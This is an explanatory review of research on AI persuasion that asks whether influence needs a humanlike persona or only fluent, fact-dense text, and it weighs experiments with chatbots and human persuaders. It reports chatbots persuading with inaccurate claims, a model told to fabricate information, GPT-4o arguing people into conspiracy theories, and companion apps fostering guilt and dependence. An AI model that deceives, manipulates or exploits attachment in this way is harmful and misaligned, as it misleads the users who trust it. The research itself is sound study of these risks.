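# Which Kinds of AI Influence Need a Humanlike Persona, and Which Need Only Fluent Text

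## Channels of influence, and how to test whether one needs a persona

AI influence is the effect of artificial intelligence systems on what people believe and do. Much of the research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of writing to produce fluent text. These chatbots can write an argument for a policy in seconds. They can also use a first name, speak of their feelings, pass for human, or keep someone company every evening for a year. Features like these make up a humanlike persona, which presents the AI as a someone. Researchers disagree about how much the persona contributes to the influence. Some think the message would be just as persuasive no matter who or what wrote it. Others think that a persona adds influence, that any fluent conversation already makes the machine a social partner, or that people trust a machine because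 it is a machine.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform users that they are dealing with an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). This rule reduces unwanted influence only if some of that influence depends on people not knowing they are dealing with an AI.

### Seven channels

People change their minds or behaviour through several psychological routes, here called channels of influence. The best-known list comes from the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who drew much of his evidence from salespeople, advertisers and fund-raisers. In *Scientific American*, Cialdini (2001) named six tendencies that lead people to say yes to a request: reciprocation, consistency, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity. His later list, in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*,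 adds unity.

Reciprocity is the felt duty to repay. When the Disabled American Veterans mailed requests for donations, about 18 percent succeeded; enclosing free address labels raised that to 35 percent. Consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done. A Chicago restaurant owner cut no-shows from 30 to 10 percent by having his receptionist stop saying "Please call if you have to change your plans" and instead ask "Will you please call?" and wait for an answer. Apparent consensus (Cialdini's social validation) is the pull of what others seem to think or do. When one man stared at the sky on a New York pavement, 4 percent of passers-by joined him; when fifteen men did it, 40 percent joined. Liking helped campus fund-raisers, who more than doubled their takings when they added "I'm a student, too." Authority helped a man in Texas who crossed the street against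 the light: 350 percent more people followed him when he wore a suit and tie than when he wore casual clothes.

Cialdini's list omits two channels, informational argument and perceived sincerity. He describes his principles as shortcuts that people use when they do not weigh all the information, and London Business School's *Influence the ultimate business skill* likewise places them beyond evidence and economic self-interest. Informational argument therefore needs its own entry. For example, it persuades a couple to buy the more expensive fridge after they compare running costs. Perceived sincerity is the belief that a speaker means what she says. A patient may agree to an operation because a neighbour who had it says she would do it again. Sincerity is distinct from liking. Cialdini cites research in which untrue compliments made people like the flatterer as much as genuine ones did. Scarcity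 can be left out because it belongs more to the thing on offer, such as the last seat on a flight, than to whoever offers it, and unity overlaps heavily with liking for people similar to oneself.

Chatbots already produce the wording that goes with most of these channels. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examines 28 sampled replies about moving from one faith to another. Appeals to consistency or commitment appeared in 23, to authority in 17, to social proof in nine, to liking in seven and to reciprocity in none. The sample is small, and the counts cover only the replies' wording, not whether it influenced anyone.

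### Which channels seem to need a someone

Cialdini's evidence comes from people dealing with people, so it doesn't settle which channels would still work if one party were a machine. An older distinction, from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), is more relevant to that question. The paper defines normative influence as influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". Meeting those expectations leads to good feeling, and failing to meet them leads to alienation. Informational influence leads a person to accept what another says as evidence about reality.

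Deutsch and Gerard's experiment separated the two kinds of influence. On 24 trials, each student matched a line against three others after seeing or hearing three fellow participants give the same, plainly wrong answer. When the students sat face to face, they gave the others' wrong answer 7.08 times on average. The average fell to 5.92 when partitions hid everyone from view and lamps on a panel showed the others' answers. It rose to 12.47 when the experimenters kept the partitions and lamps but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest mistakes. The panel provided no better evidence than before, but the students felt a greater obligation to the group, which seven of the fifteen mentioned unprompted.

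An accomplice, not the other students, controlled those lamps from a hidden switchboard. People can evidently respond to a source with no face, voice or name if they believe that humans are behind it. Deutsch and Gerard never told a group of students that a machine was lighting the lamps, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the influence depended on that belief. They did remark, though, that informational influence can come from "a measuring or computing machine", and that one could hardly call such influence normative.

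On this division, argument and authority look informational, and so does sincerity, which is evidence about how far to trust a speaker. Reciprocity and liking look normative, and apparent consensus is both. Consistency is an unusual case because Deutsch and Gerard treated a person's own earlier judgment as a source of normative pressure. Students behind the partitions who first wrote their answers on sheets they signed and handed in made 1.38 errors, compared with 5.92 for those who wrote nothing first. Those who first wrote on a private, erasable pad made 3.90. Some of the pressure to stand by one's word therefore needs no audience, while the rest seems to need one. The natural prediction is that fluent text suffices for the informational channels and that the normative ones require a machine whose expectations people care about, but a machine might trigger normative pressure much more easily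 than the theory suggests.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, classified influence by why people accept it. In compliance, people go along to gain rewards or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they go along to maintain a satisfying relationship that forms part of who they are. In internalisation, they accept a new belief or behaviour because it fits their own values. Looking back on the model in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) linked compliance to control over things people want, identification to attractiveness, and internalisation to credibility.

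Kelman tested this model by playing Black first-year college students one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The interviewee came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. The powerful speaker's influence depended on the speaker being able to see the answers, and the attractive speaker's influence depended on the students having the speaker in mind. The credible speaker's influence depended on neither. If the model carries over to AI, a persona should matter most for identification, the kind of influence the attractive speaker had, and the influence it adds should weaken once people stop thinking about the relationship. A researcher who measures opinions a minute after a friendly chat could therefore overstate the persona's influence.

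### Three things that go by the name of persona

Humanlike style is warmth, first-person speech, a name or expressed feelings in an AI that does not deny being an AI, such as an airline chatbot that introduces itself as Anna and says it is "so sorry" about a lost suitcase. Claimed humanity is when an AI says it is human or lets people believe it is, as when a language model running a dating profile tells its matches that it is a nurse in Leeds. A user has a standing relationship with an AI when, for example, she has told a companion app about her divorce night after night and has come to treat it as a confidant.

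Style, claimed humanity and relationships each change something different. Style can change the user's impression of a system even when she knows what she is talking to. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, proposed that emotions, voice and turn-taking lead people to respond to computers as social actors. Claimed humanity changes what the user believes she is talking to, and any influence it adds may be lost if she learns the truth. A relationship adds a history of disclosures, favours and habits that an opening message cannot supply. Kelman, too, built his model around a single one-way message and treated influence within long relationships as an extension that needed separate study.

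Testing one part of a persona can therefore reveal very little about the others. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. It presented itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it persuaded both groups equally. But the researchers had instructed it in both conditions to show compassion and build rapport through vulnerability, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a flat, impersonal chatbot would have been. The study also didn't test the effect of a relationship, since the median participant took only four turns.

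Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that putting a prominent "AI-generated" label on a persuasive chatbot made practically no difference. This doesn't show that passing for human confers no advantage, because the label only reminded participants of something nearly all of them already knew. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had talked with an AI, and 29.5 percent of the unlabelled group falsely remembered a label.

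### The test of dependence

To test whether a channel needs a persona, a researcher should randomly assign people to receive the text alone, the same text with a persona, or no influence attempt. Subtracting the average outcome in the last group, the control, from the average in each of the other two gives the effect without the persona and the effect with it.

Suppose a chatbot argues for a new bus line, and researchers measure support on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group chats about cooking. The numbers below are invented, and each is a shift in support beyond the control group's.

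| Shift without persona | Shift with persona | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Required | The channel works only with the persona |
| 10 | 14 | Amplifying | The channel works without it and works better with it |
| 10 | 10 | Irrelevant | The channel works equally well either way |
| 10 | 6 | Harmful | The persona weakens the influence |

"Harmful" means harmful to the persuader's success. For the person on the receiving end it may be good news.

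The control group is needed because opinions also change for other reasons. People may answer a question differently the second time, or the news may affect their views. If both groups in the bus example rose by 10 points and the cooking group did too, there would be no evidence that the chatbot had persuaded anyone, so the result could not show that it persuades without a persona. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) came close to the ideal test in one respect. Its 1,601 American participants read policy messages whose wording was identical whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. The study compared opinions before and after but had no untreated group. Chen and colleagues had one, which watched an unrelated video, but they could not strictly control the text because a live chatbot writes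 something new for each person.

Some parts of a persona are harder than others to vary without changing the message. To test the effect of claiming to be human, a researcher can change one introductory line and leave the message alone. Style is harder to isolate because it is partly made of words. The best available approach is to keep the facts and arguments the same while changing the tone, or to convey the style through a name, a face or a voice. A standing relationship is harder still to test, because the researcher has to randomly assign people to weeks of contact or none and then deliver the same message to everyone. In a live chat, people who think they are talking to a person may also write differently and so get different replies. This is a real effect of the persona, but it makes the persona's influence harder to separate from the text's.

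### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

Two of the four verdicts depend on showing that an effect is zero. A persona is "irrelevant" only if there is no difference between the persona conditions, and "required" only if there is no shift without the persona. Researchers often support such claims by reporting that a difference was not statistically significant, but this shows only that the data are compatible with zero. They may also be compatible with many other values.

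Gallegos and colleagues estimated that an AI label lowered persuasion by 1.04 points relative to a human label, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80. This is consistent with no effect, but also with a loss of nearly three points on messages that moved people by 9.74 points on average. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the estimated loss was 1.82 points, and the interval only just reached zero. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a small difference.

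An equivalence test is the better method. Before collecting data, the researcher sets the smallest difference that would matter, then checks whether the results rule out anything larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set that limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is within the limit. Their experiment was able to detect a change, because the chatbot's effect fell by 6.8 points when the card also revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions. But 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the 12.6-point shift in their unlabelled group, so a reader may reasonably find the limit generous.

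The same arithmetic can be applied to the results of Chen and colleagues, who ran no such test on their two chatbots. They estimated the gap between the "human" and AI chatbots at 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, which gives an interval of roughly 0.065 either way. The total effect was 0.363, so claiming to be human could still have added or removed up to about a fifth of the influence, but it is unlikely to have done much more than that in a short text chat on this topic.

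### Belief, liking and action

A persona might make a chatbot more likeable without making it more convincing. A researcher who measured only how warmly people felt towards the chatbot would then wrongly conclude that the persona had made it more persuasive. Deutsch and Gerard noted that people can also say things they don't believe because others expect them to. Kelman found a similar gap in his doctoral research on schoolchildren who read a message about comic books. Strong encouragement and an assured reward produced the most essays supporting the message, but the children who had more freedom changed their attitudes most.

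Recent work with AI suggests that what changes people's attitudes may not get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged British adults to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second of two studies, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

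The researchers also report no significant correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (0.05 across 15 experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies). With so few data points, this result should carry less weight than the reversal in the ranking of strategies. Still, a finding about one outcome can't be assumed to hold for the others. This matters most for reciprocity and consistency, because Cialdini's evidence concerns what people agree to do, while most experiments on AI persuasion have measured what people think.

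## The view that the message does the persuading

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and several of their co-authors hold that AI changes minds mainly by supplying many relevant claims quickly, an explanation that leaves out the persona. A man might think NASA faked the moon landings because the flag in the photographs seems to wave. A chatbot can tell him within a second that a rod along the top held the flag out, and if he then asks why there are no stars, it can explain that the camera exposures were too short to show them. On this view, he changes his mind because the chatbot has answered his reasons, and he would have changed it just as much if an astronomer had typed the same words.

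If the message does the persuading, an AI should lose its influence when it drops its claims but not when its apparent identity changes. The evidence has supported the first prediction better than the second.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often argued that conspiracy beliefs serve needs, such as a wish for control or certainty, which would make facts nearly useless against them. The researchers suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were generic. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against that evidence over three rounds. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points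 more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief in the first experiment had not rebounded significantly two months later.

Every participant knew they were dealing with an AI, so the effect did not depend on mistaking it for a person. But people with more trust in generative AI changed their minds more. This may mean that the source matters, or only that trusting people are easier to persuade, since people with more trust in institutions also changed their minds more. Even among people with minimal trust in AI, belief fell by an estimated 6.7 to 13.6 points.

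In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when the AI offered facts without trying to persuade, and when it was concise. It disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, these results don't establish that the effect was equally strong each time. But the success of the concise replies suggests that a few well-aimed facts may be enough to weaken a conspiracy belief.

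### Many claims, and some false ones

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three much larger experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

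Larger models persuaded somewhat more, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from bulk text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.50 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-source models, but only 0.63 points on average to the effect of models that companies had already post-trained.

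Personalisation added very little. Giving the models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts about demographics and politics, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. This is only weak evidence against the influence of relationships, because a close friend persuades partly through knowing the person she is talking to, and after a year of confidences she knows far more than the models were given.

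In each conversation the researchers also randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal stories, did worse than the bare instruction. It is perhaps the strategy closest to using a persona, but a chatbot has no personal stories to swap, so the poor result may reflect that limitation more than any weakness in rapport itself.

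To explain these differences, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies with a higher claim density were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The average correlation was 0.77, but because there were so few strategies to compare, the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, or from negligible to nearly perfect. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75 percent among the models that companies had post-trained.

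The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 percent of them accurate. But only 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that the AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

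Falsehood looks more like a by-product of the extra persuasion than its cause. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, too little to settle the matter. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. It could talk people into the theories as well as out of them. This is compatible with the view that the message does the persuading, which requires only that readers find the claims relevant and believable.

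A result from newer models is harder to reconcile with this view. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the information prompt from the *Science* study with a plain instruction to persuade. Its two experiments, on immigration and the minimum wage, had 19,145 participants in total. The table shows results from the second experiment, run in November 2025, as the increase over a control group in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

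| Model | Plain prompt (percentage points) | Information prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The researchers conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, because GPT-4.1 had already dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 points in the first experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok were under one point in that experiment, and in the second they were small relative to their uncertainty.

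Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change, whereas urging people to act had a strong one. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may urge action mainly on people who already seem receptive. The five-point rating of sources and numbers also isn't a count of claims. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more facts always mean more persuasion. They aren't evidence for a persona either, because the information prompt varied what the models said, not who they seemed to be. The researchers also caution that forbidding an AI to use facts in an experiment may make it a worse persuader in other ways. The same concern applies to the crucial condition in *Just the facts*, because a model arguing about the Kennedy assassination has little to say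 if it can't mention evidence.

### Against debaters and canvassers

If a message persuades through its claims, an AI that writes almost instantly should beat even very good human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policies at a time with an AI or a human persuader. The researchers didn't tell participants which they had or ask them to guess. The AI models followed the information strategy.

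The researchers used increasingly skilled groups of human persuaders, starting with ordinary online workers. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. Later they coached 43 of these debaters for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

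| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The second experiment therefore included an additional AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unconstrained AI's, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated gap 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limited AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI.

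The constrained AI, which wrote like a person and at a person's speed, was less persuasive. Participants also rated it nearly 12 points lower both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it, but 7.5 points more humanlike.

This counts against the view that seeming human is a large part of AI's influence, but it doesn't show that seeming human adds nothing. If making two-thirds fewer claims lowered the AI's effect by six points and its more human manner raised it by two, the researchers would have seen much the same result.

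The constraint also altered length, speed and claim density together, and participants felt less understood by the constrained AI and enjoyed the conversation less. The researchers suggest that long, rapid replies may give people less opportunity to think of objections. A cleaner experiment would keep every reply at, say, 150 words and vary how many of those words stated checkable facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims a group made accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between groups. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The correlation is strong, but it rests on only 13 averages, and the researchers did not randomly assign how many claims each group made. World champion debaters who make more claims than online workers probably also choose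 better ones.

One comparison fits the claim-density explanation poorly. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the humans seem to have persuaded more per claim. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained AI in the analysis, humans came out 1.4 points ahead, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. This might be a small effect of human presence, but it might equally be due to champion debaters' skill at finding the one argument that matters, or to chance.

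### Donations, and the months afterwards

The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

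The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, because this kind of information had done well in the earlier petition experiments. But it's not clear that the facts were what persuaded people. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven of the persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotional engagement and getting people to plan their donation. They also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Some of this may be a halo effect, with people who felt convinced giving high marks for everything. But the AI plainly didn't succeed by supplying facts coldly, and the researchers didn't test a version that gave the facts without the warmth.

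In a September 2026 follow-up with the same participants, the AI's effect on those who had discussed policies five to ten months earlier had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation.

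The decay looks faster than in the conspiracy experiments, where belief had not rebounded after two months, though the comparison is rough because the delays differ. It may also be easier to keep believing a conclusion about a past event than to keep an opinion on a live political issue, where people continue to hear new arguments from the other side. Either way, most of the opinion change from a single conversation about policy seems to be temporary, even when the persuader is an AI that can outdo a world champion.

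### The same message from a different speaker

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) changed who appeared to be speaking while leaving the message alone. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and separately gave the model either a neutral or a humanlike conversational tone. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about five. Neither the apparent speaker nor the tone made a significant difference.

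This is the best direct support for the view, since it tests claimed humanity and humanlike style in the same experiment. One weakness is that the researchers never said the "expert" was human. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of that group wrote as if they had talked to a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Another weakness is that more people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 percent versus 42.7 percent), although the result held when the researchers counted the dropouts as unmoved.

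Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that ignored both speaker and tone. A Bayes factor measures how much better one statistical model fits the evidence than another. This comparison removed six terms at once, including every combination of speaker, tone and type of belief, so it doesn't show how large the effect of the speaker alone could be and still be consistent with the data.

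Gallegos and colleagues found that whether a message was labeled as AI or human made no significant difference to how much it persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was, or how willing they were to share it. About nine in ten participants or more believed the label they saw. Older participants, though, responded less well to an AI label than to a human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. The researchers had asked for messages built on evidence and expert endorsement, and they suspect that people accept this sort of writing from almost anyone. They expect an AI label to weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more. If they are right, their experiment and Boissin's both used the kind of message for which the messenger matters least.

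The clearest contrary result comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, August 2026), which adapted the same procedure for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, with participants who had negative attitudes to the vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the replies, and a second step rewrote them all in a humanlike tone. Some participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Others believed that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes made this more believable. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 under the human one. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

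On these numbers, claiming to be human amplifies persuasion. The main weakness is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, leaving 182 in the human-label group. Those 87 may have been more sceptical than the rest. If they had responded like the people who saw the AI label, including them would reduce the gap between the labels from 5.9 points to about 4.0. If the conversation hadn't changed their views at all, the gap would be only about 1.4. Another possible problem is that people may find a chatbot odd or even sly if it has an AI label but a chatty human tone, though Boissin and colleagues saw no sign of this when they combined the same label and tone.

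The reason the two experiments disagree is uncertain. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that public attitudes toward chatbots may have worsened between the experiments. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment can test them. The difference in human speakers may also explain the disagreement. Boissin's was an "expert", which invites deference and perhaps some suspicion of being lectured, while Ballot's were students, journalists and trainees. For now, the claim that the message does the persuading "whoever seems to be speaking" is too strong for AI persuasion in general, even where the AI relies on argument.

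The view's own evidence also gives a reason to expect the speaker to matter somewhat. Participants in the contest with experts could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how much people thought their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. People who can't check a claim have to trust the speaker, so thirty-seven claims persuade only someone who thinks the speaker is reasonably honest and well informed. Most chatbots may already seem honest and informed enough, in which case a persona would add little on most topics. But a speaker can also fail to seem so. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that leading people to see a chatbot as politically biased weakened its influence. Under the stronger of two treatments, they also rated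 it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive.

### Persuasion between strangers

The experiments behind this view were set up in a way that made it hard for a relationship to matter. Survey participants argued with an unfamiliar partner for about ten minutes and then left. In the contest with experts, the human persuaders were also strangers, so the AI never competed with someone the participant knew, such as a sister or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective.

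The AI experiments have the same gap. None of them gave people weeks with a chatbot before it tried to persuade them, so none tested an established relationship. If a single conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points and 1.9 remain at follow-up, how often someone returns to the chatbot could matter more than how many claims it makes in one conversation. People may return because the chatbot is useful or because they have grown fond of it, and claim density doesn't predict which reason will bring them back more often.

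## The view that a humanlike persona adds influence of its own

Suppose a widower chats every evening with a companion app called Rosa, and one night it mentions a savings account with better interest that he has already seen advertised and ignored. If he moves his money because the suggestion came from Rosa, the persona has influenced him in a way the information alone did not.

The amplification argument generalises from cases like this one. If a humanlike persona makes people more willing to believe an AI and act on what it says, the persona also makes the AI more dangerous when someone misuses it or when it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari complain that people who worry about AI overemphasise harms from "subversion rather than seduction".

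In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) give one of the fullest accounts of how a humanlike persona might influence users. They list 19 humanlike features, from saying "I" to professing loneliness when the user is away, and argue that these could lead to harm through trust and emotional attachment. A user who trusts and depends on an assistant "may grant it excessive influence over their beliefs and actions", for example by adopting a beloved companion's opinions or leaving decisions to it entirely. In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) warn of large-scale manipulation by systems that write more persuasively, and with more apparent empathy, than many people do. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) ask what could be more effective than "a trusted companion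 casually recommending a product in conversation".

Other writers share only part of this worry. In a 2023 essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AIs that pass for people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". His concern was AI that claims to be human. Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft AI in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, mainly fears that people will believe AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights. But he also expects an AI's memory of its users to foster trust, and thinks people may start to seek its approval. He calls his ideas "highly speculative".

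Because of these differences, if telling people that a chatbot is human adds little to its influence, that would count against Dennett's view, but Akbulut and colleagues can reply that the widower knows Rosa is an app. The consumer group Public Citizen also argues that humanlike design can deceive people who don't mistake the AI for a person. For the same reason, Peter and colleagues want the law to require disclosure but don't expect it to be enough.

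### Five premises

Put step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some channels of influence need a partner whom people credit with feelings, intentions or loyalty.
2. A humanlike persona leads people to credit an AI with these things.
3. Those channels change people's decisions as well as their feelings.
4. Their effect adds to the effect of argument.
5. One developer or operator controls the persona for very many users at once.

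If the last premise alone were false, Rosa would still influence the widower more than a plain chatbot would, but nobody could exploit that advantage across millions of conversations.

### Crediting an AI with feelings

The idea that some kinds of influence require a humanlike persona comes mostly from research on people. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) relies on Cialdini's observation that people agree more readily to requests from those they like, and Kelman's concept of identification also supports the idea. Guilt may be the clearest example involving AI. Akbulut and colleagues, drawing on research into the companion app Replika, warn that users may feel responsible for an AI's well-being and guilty when they can't meet its supposed needs. People rarely feel guilty about neglecting a search engine,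 so this influence does seem to depend on users believing that the AI has feelings.

Researchers could refute the premise by showing that people who believe an AI has no inner life still repay its favours, keep their promises to it and give in when it expresses disappointment as much as other people do. This wouldn't refute the whole argument, because a persona might still influence people who simply like it, as a cartoon tiger can sell cereal to adults who know it is a drawing.

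There is plenty of evidence that people credit AI with a mind. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, they still do so after researchers tell them the system is artificial. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review, reports that many participants took a model's conversational cues as signs of emotional or social abilities. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a survey in which people who saw Replika as more humanlike also formed deeper relationships with it and disclosed more. The survey can't show which came first, since growing fond of an app may also lead people to see it as humanlike.

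It is less clear that the persona is responsible. *The Embodied Hijack* also reports that people most reliably ascribe beliefs and goals to systems that produce language and respond to what users say, and a plain chatbot does both. Akbulut and colleagues themselves count natural language as a humanlike cue. The premise would be false if people randomly assigned to a plain chatbot credited it with as much feeling and loyalty as others credited to Rosa, even if both ratings were high.

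Some humanlike features seem to add influence. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people placed more emotional trust in a voice assistant with a realistic voice than in one with a synthetic voice. But none of these findings concerns loyalty, which probably matters most when an AI companion recommends a savings account.

### From fondness to decisions

There is less evidence about how these impressions affect what people believe or decide. El-Sayed and colleagues describe six features that build trust and rapport, such as flattery and mirroring, and nine that make an AI seem human, such as a name or a shifting gaze. They say they kept only mechanisms that the literature clearly links to persuasion, but most of the findings they describe for individual features concern impressions. People enjoy an interaction more when the system mirrors them, feel more connected to an agent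 that moves its gaze, and rate a robot more favourably when it gestures. They describe no finding in which any of the six rapport-building features changed a user's belief or decision.

Their best evidence on this point is a 2015 study by Tam, which they cite as showing that humanlike appeals work especially well on people seeking social connection. If this holds for chatbots, an experiment on a general sample could find a small average effect and miss a large one among these people.

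Akbulut and colleagues have evidence about one kind of behaviour, self-disclosure. Users who trust a humanlike system tell it things they would normally share only with a close friend, partner or relative. Confiding in a chatbot is a decision that may give an operator useful material for later persuasion, but it isn't the same as taking the chatbot's advice. On advice, they write that users "may" feel compelled to agree and "might" defer, which are reasonable predictions but not findings.

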